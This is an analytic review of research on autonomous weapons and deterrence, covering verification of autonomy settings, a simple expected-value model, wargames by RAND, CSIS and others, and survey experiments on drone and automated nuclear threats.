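In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen. This is a serious problem for a state that hands control to autonomous weapons, because its adversary can't easily see that it has done so. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy is mostly software and might amount to a single checkbox on a screen. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical from the outside. Even if a state let inspectors examine its software, it could change the settings back within minutes of their leaving.

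Horowitz told The Economist that limits on autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques", according to Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*. *When Speed Kills* adds that governments would struggle even to write an agreement while they are unsure what the weapons can do.

Deterrence suffers because a defender cannot easily prove whether it has set its weapons to fire automatically or kept people in control. This weakens both the threat of automatic fire and the reassurance that human control would offer.

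*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) considers a naval blockade in which an adversary's crewed ships approach the defender's unmanned vessels, which will attack anything that comes within a set distance. The outcome depends on whether the unmanned vessels behave predictably and whether the defender has convinced the adversary that they do.

| | Adversary is convinced | Adversary is not convinced |
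|---|---|---|
| **Machines are predictable** | Tripwire deterrence: both sides know where the line is | Single-side uncertainty: the adversary may test a line that is real |
| **Machines are unpredictable** | Tripwire bluff: stable until the adversary finds out | Brinkmanship: neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of the four and recommends testing such weapons in the open, so that adversaries can see how reliable they are. Open tests also help adversaries copy the weapons or find countermeasures, but Sacks accepts this, partly because an adversary that sees one new weapon may assume that the defender is hiding better ones.

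Open testing can show that the vessels attack reliably in autonomous mode, but not that they will be in that mode during a crisis. Sacks suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation could show determination. But if the crew can switch it back just as easily, the move commits the government to almost nothing, so a bluffing government could make it too.

One possible technical remedy is the tamper-resistant "glass box" proposed by Altmann and Sauer, which would record the data passing between a weapon and its operators. The recordings could help investigators after an incident, but they would not reassure an adversary while it was happening. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that special chips might one day let states check limits on each other's military systems. It acknowledges that a state could stop the checks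 at any moment, though the arrangement might hold if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind.

### Misread restraint and accidents

Deterrence also requires each side to recognise when the other is holding back. A captain who turns away at the last moment, for example, relies on the opposing crew to see the turn as restraint. Sacks cites a wargame to argue that autonomous systems are worse than people at reading such signals, and adds that systems built to exploit openings quickly may escalate where a person would hesitate. Making threats more credible does not solve this problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), two copies of a language model with highly credible threats still escalated quickly in a simulated nuclear crisis.

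Altmann and Sauer worry most about swarms that face each other at close range. Software might mistake sunlight on metal for a rocket flame and return fire within a fraction of a second. During the Cold War, people caught several false warnings of nuclear attack because even a ballistic missile gave them 10 to 30 minutes to check.

They support this with examples of algorithms that reacted to each other in ways nobody had intended. In 2011, the pricing software of two booksellers on Amazon drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed until automatic safeguards suspended trading, but no authority can suspend a battle between two states. The comparison is limited because armed forces expect their opponents to be hostile and can build in delays or limits on firing. But delays would reduce the speed that made the weapons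 attractive, and each side would have to trust the other to accept them.

Accidents harm reassurance most when nobody can recall the weapon. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States loses contact with autonomous submersibles that it sent to sink Chinese warships during a war. Two weeks later, after a ceasefire, one of the submersibles sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot stop the others, and China breaks off the talks. Lonergan argues more generally that reassurance can fail even when a government can call off its machines, if the adversary is not sure that it can.

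An accident can also help end a crisis. Leys suggests that if a Russian air-defence system shot down a Turkish jet and Moscow blamed a malfunction, NATO governments could accept the explanation, true or not, as a reason not to retaliate. Leys also expects clashes between unmanned patrols to become more common but less dangerous, because a destroyed drone leaves no grieving family. This is plausible when machines destroy other machines, but the Chinese cruiser would have had a crew, so its loss would be much harder to excuse.

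### An illustration

A small model shows how these effects combine. Its numbers are invented and put the challenger close to the point where it would change its mind.

A challenger is deciding whether to attack. If it stays put, it gains and loses nothing. If it attacks, it gains 10 if unopposed and loses 20 if it meets an effective response. Let *q* be the chance of an effective response, as the challenger sees it. The expected value of attacking is then

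10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*.

This is negative when *q* is greater than 1/3, so a challenger that cares only about expected value is deterred when it puts the chance of an effective response above one in three.

To respond effectively, the defender must be both willing (resolve) and able (capability). If the two are independent, *q* is the product of their probabilities. Before teaming, the challenger estimates resolve at 0.5 and capability at 0.6, so *q* is 0.30. Attacking is worth 10 − 9 = +1, so deterrence fails.

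Teaming raises capability to 0.8. It also lowers perceived resolve to 0.45, assuming the machines have replaced some tripwire troops. The chance of an effective response rises to 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. Attacking is now worth 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, so deterrence holds.

Now suppose that commanders distrust the machines and use them only half the time, falling back on the old capability of 0.6 for the rest. Average capability is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7 and *q* is 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315. Attacking is worth +0.55, so deterrence fails again. Horowitz's 2026 article suggests that this might happen during "trust gaps", periods when a technology works better than its users believe. These can come after an early period in which users tend to expect too much of it.

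Finally, suppose that commanders use the machines fully, but the machines have a 5 per cent chance of striking a challenger that stays put. If such a strike also lowers the challenger's payoff by 20, staying put is worth −1 instead of 0. The challenger is then deterred only if 10 − 30*q* is less than −1, so *q* must exceed 11/30, or about 0.367, and the earlier value of 0.36 is no longer enough.

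| | Resolve × capability | *q* | *q* needed | Value of attacking | Value of staying put | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaming | 0.50 × 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.333 | +1.00 | 0 | Attack |
| Teaming, fully used | 0.45 × 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.333 | −0.80 | 0 | Deterred |
| Teaming, used half the time | 0.45 × 0.70 | 0.315 | 0.333 | +0.55 | 0 | Attack |
| Teaming, fully used, 5% accidents | 0.45 × 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.367 | −0.80 | −1.00 | Attack |

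If there are no accidental strikes and the other numbers stay the same, deterrence holds only if commanders use the machines at least 70 per cent of the time. If commanders always use them, it holds only if the chance of an accidental strike stays below 4 per cent. These margins are narrow because the challenger is almost indifferent between attacking and holding back. Commanders' trust affects the outcome only when the challenger's gain from attacking is in a middle range. If the gain were only 4, the challenger would be deterred in all four cases, and if it were 20, it would attack in all four.

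The model also assumes that the challenger can see how the defender uses its force. If the challenger did not know that commanders were leaving the machines unused half the time, it would still estimate *q* at 0.36 and be deterred. Secrecy can also hurt the defender. A challenger that saw the soldiers leave but assumed the machines contributed nothing would estimate *q* at 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, which is lower than before teaming.

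The fall in resolve is also open to dispute, because Sterbenz and Trager's argument implies that cheap machines would raise resolve against a weak challenger. The accident result depends on the further assumption that attacking frees the challenger from the risk of an accidental strike, perhaps because the attack would destroy the machines first. If the challenger faced the same risk whether or not it attacked, the two losses would cancel out and the threshold would return to 1/3.

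With a 5 per cent accident risk, using the machines less in every situation doesn't help. Halving their use might halve the risk to 2.5 per cent, which lowers the threshold to 0.35, but *q* drops to 0.315. More selective use could work. Suppose three-fifths of the accidents would happen in one-tenth of situations, such as crowded airspace. If commanders switch the machines off only in those situations, capability falls slightly to 0.78 and *q* to 0.351, while the accident risk falls to 2 per cent and the threshold to 0.347. Deterrence then holds, because *q* is slightly above the threshold.

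## Wargames on deterrence and escalation with autonomous systems

In a wargame, people play the decision-makers in an invented conflict, and researchers record their choices and how they argue about them. Wargames let researchers watch officers and officials respond to forces that have rarely or never met in a real crisis. Researchers run an exploratory game to discover problems they had not thought of. In an analytic game, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses the term, they control the details of the scenario and run it enough times to test a specific hypothesis. Games on autonomous systems range from a single exploratory game to an experiment with 48 teams.

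### Machine speed in RAND's game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), published by the US research organisation RAND, describes an exploratory wargame. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if forces made decisions at machine speed.

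In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines escalated "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The fighting killed people, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature", although the team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. The second conclusion conflicts with Leys's argument that South Korea would doubt an American promise if robots replaced the soldiers on its border. Both of RAND's conclusions could be true if allies care mostly about the replacement force's capability, while adversaries fear killing soldiers more than destroying machines.

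Some players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This shows that people will try to send such a signal, but not that it works. Players can tell each other what they have done, whereas a real adversary would have great difficulty seeing a software setting.

A single game cannot show how much of the escalation came from speed, because there was no slower version to compare it with. The game also used no real autonomous weapons, so the machines behaved only as the designers or players imagined they would. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games. The game's result is good evidence that inadvertent escalation at machine speed is plausible, but not that it is likely.

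### Losing a drone and losing a crew

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used several small games to test whether losing a drone provokes a milder response than losing a crewed aircraft. The drones had remote pilots, so the games tested the effect of having no crew aboard, not the effect of machines making decisions.

Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing a US planning cell at a regional air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft flying over an American ally. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The teams had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

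| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, if it was easy | 2 |

Seven teams is a tiny sample, but chance alone would rarely produce this result. If the same three teams would have recommended strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three.

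The players' discussions may explain why the responses differed. Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Most of the discussion, though, was less emotional and concerned how to prevent further attacks without starting a war.

The crewed version of the games differed from the drone version in both the type of aircraft and the four deaths, so the games could not separate the effects of the two. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US officers about a similar incident, varying whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, was captured or returned safely. Even when the pilot survived, officers chose a stronger response on average than they did for a drone.

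Some real incidents follow the same pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. However, Russia may have reacted more strongly to the jet partly because it was the second shootdown in two months. After Iran destroyed a $130 million Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack.

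These results are more encouraging about escalation than about deterrence. An adversary that expects only a protest has little reason not to shoot at drones, and Lin-Greenberg reports this effect in another of the wargames. Milder responses could therefore lead to more frequent attacks. Suppose, for example, that the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to retaliatory strikes 60 per cent of the time and the loss of a drone 10 per cent of the time. Drone losses would lead to as many strikes as crewed aircraft losses if adversaries shot down drones six times as often.

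The drone teams tried to deter further attacks. One sent forces to the contested area as a show of strength. Another planned to have fighter jets escort later drone flights and threatened to respond to the next attack with force. The escort would probably make the threat more believable, but only by putting pilots back in danger, which removes much of the benefit of using a drone.

The restraint may also have limits. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks could provoke a harsher response, especially from a country with few drones. The Predator was an old model that one player called "mostly disposable", so players might have reacted differently to losing a scarce drone carrying secret equipment.

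### Not knowing the rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises that the think tank held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. In the scenario, players advised Green State, which had a treaty to defend Orange State against Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

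CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how much Purple relied on it. The AI was software for processing intelligence and supporting decisions across the government and armed forces, so the exercise is more relevant to decision-support systems than to autonomous weapons.

Purple's moves were scripted and became more violent whatever the players did. The first round was a crisis without fighting, in which each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at bases in Orange State and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After the attacks, players chose a military response and the part of Purple's network they most wanted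 to hit.

| Decision | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the crisis | Several tools, including diplomacy | Several tools, including diplomacy | No |
| Preferred target | Data processing and decision-making | Weapons | No |
| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Response to the large attack | Limited strikes | More aggressive conventional attack | Yes |

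CSIS presents the first result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But the result was not significant, which could also mean that the experiment was too small to find an effect. If the groups had 14 and 15 players and about half of each group chose a military response, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 36 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed even a large effect.

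The real uncertainty is greater because players discussed the crisis with their group. One persuasive player could have influenced the whole group, so 29 players provide less information than 29 people deciding alone. Lin-Greenberg avoided this problem by counting each team as one observation.

Both groups faced a rival with AI, and the exercise compared knowing about that AI with not knowing. It therefore could not show whether AI itself makes a crisis more dangerous, and a larger sample would not solve this. CSIS acknowledges part of the problem by suggesting that future games include a rival with no AI.

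Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking its decision-making systems to slow the conflict and give people time to respond. They worried about hitting data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. Players who did not know preferred to destroy weapons, since that would help however Purple made its decisions. Some feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old data and giving worse advice. CSIS concludes that AI will change how states choose targets, but chance could explain the difference in targets between the two groups, so establishing that would require more players.

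The more aggressive response in the third round is the strongest result, but it needs to be replicated. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the six would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The players said they wanted to make up for their ignorance with a stronger blow that might end the fighting. If leaders think this way, a state that hides its AI capabilities could suffer a heavier attack.

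### Whether to let the ships fire

In the largest of these games, players had to decide whether to let a weapon fire by itself. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the decisions of 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams played senior US officials in a crisis near Taiwan, set in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group, whose crews struggled to track them.

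The group's commander asked permission to switch on a new AI system that linked the ships' defences. The system could fire by itself or wait for a person's decision, and was 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat when it fired by itself. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Teams chose from seven rules for opening fire, including automatic fire, AI targeting with a person firing, full human control and holding fire "at all costs".

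The researchers randomly varied how accurate the system had been in tests (70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent) and how well its crew had trained. Neither had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended.

This is surprising, because the officers in Lushenko's study trusted precise systems considerably more. Precision may have mattered more to those officers because each rated nine systems and could compare them, while each team in the game saw only one accuracy figure. Accuracy may also affect trust more than it affects decisions. Or the game may have had too few teams to detect a moderate effect. With 24 teams at each accuracy level, the margin of error for the difference between two levels would be about 28 percentage points for a rule that half the teams chose.

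A team might also reasonably make the same decision at both accuracy levels. The scenario involved hundreds of incidents over three days. If the system assessed 300 boats and aircraft, it would make about 15 mistakes at 95 per cent accuracy and 60 at 80 per cent. A team that thought one wrongful sinking could start a war might reject automatic fire in both cases.

In the second part of the game, the president used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it killed Chinese militia members by mistake. China then either claimed control of the sea and airspace around Taiwan or condemned the attack but called for calm. The teams' responses depended on which China did, so the experts seem to have paid attention to China's intentions even after a deadly accident. The game does not show whether they would treat an AI's mistake differently from a person's, because every team faced the same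 kind of accident.

Lamparth and colleagues also had language models simulate the teams. The human teams were less likely than those simulated by two of the three models to choose AI targeting with a person firing, which might suggest caution about AI. But they were also less likely than those simulated by any of the models to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. The paper's overall aggressiveness score doesn't help settle whether the human teams were more cautious about AI, because it counts automatic fire and full human control as equally aggressive.

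Players' preferences were clearer in a game that the Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran in autumn 2025. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Keating (2026) describes taking part in the game, which appears to have used the same scenario from the Chinese side. The players were congressional or policy staff and China specialists in Washington. The AI system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire, and none changed this as the crisis got worse.

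The system then malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway. It is unclear how this could happen if the system needed a person's order to fire, but the scenario required an accident, so players never found out whether human control would have prevented one. They also never lost a ship because someone took too long to approve a shot, which is the main drawback of human control. The players' choice of human control is good evidence of what cautious officials prefer at the start of a crisis, but much weaker evidence of what they would do after a missile got through.

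### Rules for uncrewed fleets

Hoover also ran a tabletop exercise with CNAS on how to prevent such accidents, described in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). The scenario was a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future, in which the United States and China both deployed large fleets of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft.

Existing rules for avoiding collisions suit such fleets badly because some cover only crewed vessels and others require precautions such as a constant lookout. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Tom Shugart of CNAS, who convened the game, argued that this would have little downside because the United States would probably program its vessels to follow such rules anyway.

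Such rules might provide some of the reassurance that promises about autonomy settings cannot, because China could see whether an uncrewed boat kept its distance. But the players' support for the rules is expert opinion, and the game did not measure whether the rules would reduce accidents. Shugart had also written the proposals that the game examined.

### Where the games disagree

| Game | Size | What the researchers varied | What the design could not show |
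|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | One game | Nothing | How much speed contributed to escalation |
| Lin-Greenberg | 28 people in 7 teams | Drone or crewed aircraft | The effect of autonomy |
| CSIS | 29 people in two exercises | Knowledge of the rival's AI | The effect of the rival having AI at all |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 people in 48 teams | Accuracy, crew training and China's posture | Whether human control prevents accidents |

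The CSIS wargame does not refute RAND's finding on escalation, although the two appear to disagree about whether AI causes it. RAND's finding concerned the speed at which autonomous systems acted, in a game where all sides had them. CSIS scripted the rival's moves and gave its players time to deliberate, so two automated forces could never react to each other, which was the process RAND was studying. RAND's game is still open to CSIS's criticism that earlier claims about AI and escalation rely on scenarios and illustrative games.

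The disagreement about autonomy settings is more serious. RAND's players changed the settings to signal resolve, while the groups in the 2025 game kept a person in control throughout. The 2025 players may have been more careful because they were deciding about a system that had never been in combat and might immediately kill Americans. RAND's players may also have felt freer to experiment while only machines were being destroyed. Running both scenarios with the same players would help show which explanation is right.

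Commanders in battle may prefer more autonomy than officials in a crisis do. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial wargame to simulate fights between small American and Russian ground units. Compared with crewed or fully autonomous vehicles, remotely operated ones had weaknesses that the enemy could easily exploit. The rules allowed countermeasures such as jamming. If real battles are similar, a government that insists on human control could face pressure from its own units to loosen it once the enemy starts jamming.

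Players also used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts, and often explicitly as bait. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, since commanders who care less about losing a machine have less reason to keep it out of danger. It would also give an adversary more chances to shoot at machines. RAND and Lin-Greenberg agree that human deaths change a crisis. This is the best-supported finding from the games because it appeared in an open-ended scenario, a randomised comparison and a survey.

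All of these games are more informative about how Americans respond than about deterrence. Lin-Greenberg's players represented US planners, and CSIS says future games should include more players from other countries. Washington policy specialists played the Chinese side in the 2025 game, so its decisions show what American experts expect Chinese leaders to do, and those expectations may be wrong. Players in any game also risk nothing, so they may take chances that real leaders would avoid.

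Larger samples would help with the statistical problems, and language models could in theory provide thousands of simulated players at little cost. But Lamparth and colleagues found that their simulated teams made much the same choices whether the researchers described the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Researchers would still need to compare their choices with those of human teams in the same scenario before using them to estimate how people would behave.

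## Surveys and experiments on whether automated or unmanned threats are believed

The wargames mostly recorded how the side with the machines behaves, but deterrence depends on what the other side believes and does. A threat is credible but not effective if the target believes it and still does not give way. One government may defend an ally even if it puts the chance of a nuclear strike at 40 per cent, while another may back down at 5 per cent because a strike would be so terrible.

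The main studies concern armed drones flown by people and nuclear weapons launched by a computer. Conventional human-machine teams fall between the two.

### Cheap drones and the will to keep fighting

Amy Zegart argues in *Cheap fights, credible threats* that threats made with cheap weapons can be convincing, contrary to the theory that threats need costly signals. She draws on a survey of 259 foreign military officers. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes them as highly experienced and says they were taking classes at the US National Defense University and the Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. Zegart focused on the next generation of armed drones, essentially fighter jets without pilots, rather than the slower Predators and Reapers. She asked the officers to rate the importance of considerations from 1 to 7 and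 to predict how far armed drones would spread.

Zegart concludes that costly signals are less credible than theorists assume and that drones let states show resolve in new ways. Wars have become longer and less conclusive, so a state shows its resolve more by continuing to fight than by starting. A target may hope to outlast an enemy that is losing pilots, but has much less hope against one that barely notices its losses. Drones also make it more certain that particular people will be punished. Zegart draws here on criminology, which finds that the certainty of punishment often deters better than its severity. For example, cameras at traffic lights reduced violations more than extra police patrols and higher fines did.

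Zegart's argument covers only states with armed drones that threaten states without them. It is consistent with Sterbenz and Trager's on threats by strong states against weak ones. Four in five of the officers thought 50 states or fewer would have armed drones within a decade, so they expected such unequal contests to remain possible. Zegart also expects targets to develop countermeasures, which would raise the cost of a drone campaign and weaken the threat.

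Senior officers are better respondents for this purpose than students or the general public, because some of them will have to judge real threats. But countries that send officers to American war colleges are mostly on good terms with the United States, so few of these officers were likely to answer from the viewpoint of a country it might threaten. The survey also recorded their opinions about what makes a threat believable, which may differ from how they would respond to a real one.

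### Drones that never seem to leave

Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the use of drones against terrorists. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarises their article as arguing that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes can do serious harm to a group, but also make it harder to communicate a clear threat, make it credible and promise restraint. A militant who hears a drone overhead every day cannot easily tell whether it is there to warn or preparing to strike, or know whether giving way would make it leave.

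Some of this difficulty may come from the targets rather than the drones. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, argued that deterrence theory fits terrorists and hackers poorly because their leadership is often opaque and they may not weigh gains against losses as states do. Grieco and Hutto (2026), in *Can Drones Coerce?*, call for more research on other remote technologies, so their findings may not apply to every unmanned weapon.

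The problem of reassurance probably applies to states. Zegart acknowledges that an adversary facing armed drones is never sure when hostilities might begin or end. The low cost of using drones makes a state's threat to continue for years more believable, but it makes a promise to stop if the adversary complies less believable, because the state saves little by stopping. The officers' answers support Zegart much more on the threat to continue than on the promise to stop.

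### Whether anyone would retaliate for a drone

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* compared unmanned and crewed aircraft more directly in a 2016 survey experiment. Half of the 259 Americans recruited online read about military drones over disputed territory, and the other half read about crewed aircraft.

| Action | Approval if the aircraft is a drone | Approval if it is crewed |
|---|---|---|
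| Shoot down the other country's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing one's own aircraft, shoot down the adversary's next one | 23% | 64% |

CNAS also surveyed 656 people with an interest in defence, nearly half of whom had served in the military. They were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and less willing to retaliate when a drone was shot down. The responses of 263 people in India differed in the same direction, but those differences were not statistically significant.

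People are therefore readier to shoot at drones and less ready to retaliate when one is lost, which makes an unmanned patrol a weak tripwire. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drone operations are less likely than crewed ones to grow into wider conflicts, which is consistent with the low support for retaliation. Respondents with military service were more willing than others to retaliate for a lost drone, but no more willing to retaliate for a lost crewed aircraft, possibly because they regard an attack as hostile even if nobody dies. An adversary that judged the likely response from public opinion could therefore underestimate the response officers would recommend.

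CNAS measured what people would approve of their own side doing, not what they expected an enemy to do. Its results show what a well-informed adversary should believe about threats to retaliate for an attack on a drone, but real adversaries may be badly informed.

### A nuclear threat with and without a person

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automated or unmanned threats are believed. They first described their experiments in *Out of the Loop* and published the final version in *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

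The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that Russia's artificial intelligence would launch a weapon automatically if early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the launch system was switched on.

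Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They measured effectiveness by asking whether respondents would support Britain using missiles or strike aircraft alongside its allies, which would cross the line. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO did not cross the line.

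The researchers ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they surveyed 800 British citizens, matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity. In February 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 more using a revised version, which omitted the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision because a real automated system might include an override. In October 2024 they gave the revised version to 117 Members of Parliament.

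| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

### What the public believed and what it would do

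The effect on credibility is the best-supported result because it appeared in both samples of the public. It also seems to have been no weaker with the milder wording. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report a rise of over 13 points among "over 1,000 British citizens", apparently the second sample.

Removing the human may not have caused the whole rise. The automated version also described a further public announcement by Putin and a launch system that was already running, while the human version described only an order. Some respondents may have raised their estimate because Russia had visibly prepared to launch. A fairer comparison would have given the human version a similar sign of preparation, such as missile crews on alert.

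Automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by 12 points but reduced support for the use of force by at most about five points. In the first sample, total support for crossing the line was between 42 and 47 per cent in both conditions, although the share who "strongly opposed" crossing it was 20 per cent when the threat was automated and 10.9 per cent when it was not. In the second sample, the effect on support was in the same direction but not significant.

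In the earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that greater credibility accounts for over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. Much of the effect could therefore have other causes. The estimate is also uncertain because people who already wanted to stay out of the war may have rated nuclear use as likely to justify their answer.

Schwartz and Horowitz found that automating the nuclear threat did not significantly change how threatening the public found Russia or its support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. They had predicted that automation would harm the side that uses it, for example by frightening the target into rearming. They suggest that an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed these answers close to their limits.

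### Why fear of accidents may not help

In the first sample, automation raised the perceived chance of accidental use slightly more than the perceived chance of a strike if NATO crossed the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could make a target more willing to give way. But a target that gives way is still exposed to an accident as long as the system stays on. Only the extra danger of crossing the line should deter it, and automation hardly changed that danger.

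The MPs' average estimates make the calculation possible.

| MPs' estimate | Person decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Accidental nuclear use if it does not | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Extra danger from crossing the line | 12.2 points | 10.9 points |

The MPs put the chance of an accidental nuclear strike above one in four even if NATO held back. On these figures, NATO crossing the line raises the perceived risk of a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points when Putin decides and 11 when a computer does, so automation gives no additional reason to hold back. The subtraction is rough, because the second question covers only mistaken launches and some MPs may also have feared a deliberate attack after a NATO retreat. Fear of accidents would favour Russia if the MPs thought that conceding Estonia would end the crisis and lead Putin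 to switch the system off, but the experiment did not measure whether they thought so.

### MPs who gave way without believing more

MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, though they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. The survey would probably have detected an effect on credibility as large as the public's 12 points, since the same MPs gave a significantly higher chance of nuclear use after an explicit threat from Putin than after a vague one, and that difference was less than four points.

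The nine-point result is more fragile. It corresponds to about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. On the original seven-point scale, average opposition to crossing the line rose only from 2.8 to 3.0, which would happen if fewer than one MP in five moved by a single step. Schwartz and Horowitz report a p-value of about 0.04 for this change, and their note suggests that they tested for a change in only one direction. If so, the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. Each MP also read both versions, one after the other, and could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which such guessing had little effect on answers.

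Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations for the difference, if it is real. One is that MPs had the same best guess about a computer as about Putin but less confidence in it, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. The MPs may then have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case damnation is real.

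That comparison is of limited help because it applies to both versions of the threat. An MP who sees a 38.5 per cent chance of a nuclear strike from Putin already has a strong reason to avoid the worst outcome. Being unsure whether the true figure is 20 or 60 per cent should not matter to someone who cares only about the average result, since the average is still 40. Uncertainty could explain the split if MPs, like many people, dislike unknown risks more than known ones. It could also explain the split if they imagined a computer firing many weapons where Putin might fire one, because the question asked only about the chance of at least one. Asking MPs for a range of estimates and a likely number of weapons would help test both possibilities.

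The other explanation is political. MPs may have thought that voters would forgive a retreat more easily if Parliament could blame an unprecedented doomsday machine. This fits the split, since an MP could consider the machine a better excuse without considering it more dangerous. The public did consider automated threats more credible, so the excuse might work. But the MPs were answering a survey rather than casting a recorded vote, and nobody asked them how voters would react. An experiment could test whether the need for an excuse matters by telling some MPs that the decision would be secret and others that it would be public.

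Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation made Russia's threats "more credible and effective", but they call the effects modest and somewhat inconsistent. Threats were both more credible and more effective only in the first sample, which read the starkest wording. With the milder wording, the public found the threat more credible but did not significantly change its views on fighting, while MPs changed their views on fighting but did not find the threat more credible.

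### From nuclear launch to conventional teams

These results apply only loosely to conventional human-machine teams. The experiment compared Putin with a computer, whereas a team leaves some decisions to people. A Patriot crew that can halt an automatic engagement can still back down, so by Schwartz and Horowitz's reasoning its threat should gain less credibility than one that a computer carries out alone.

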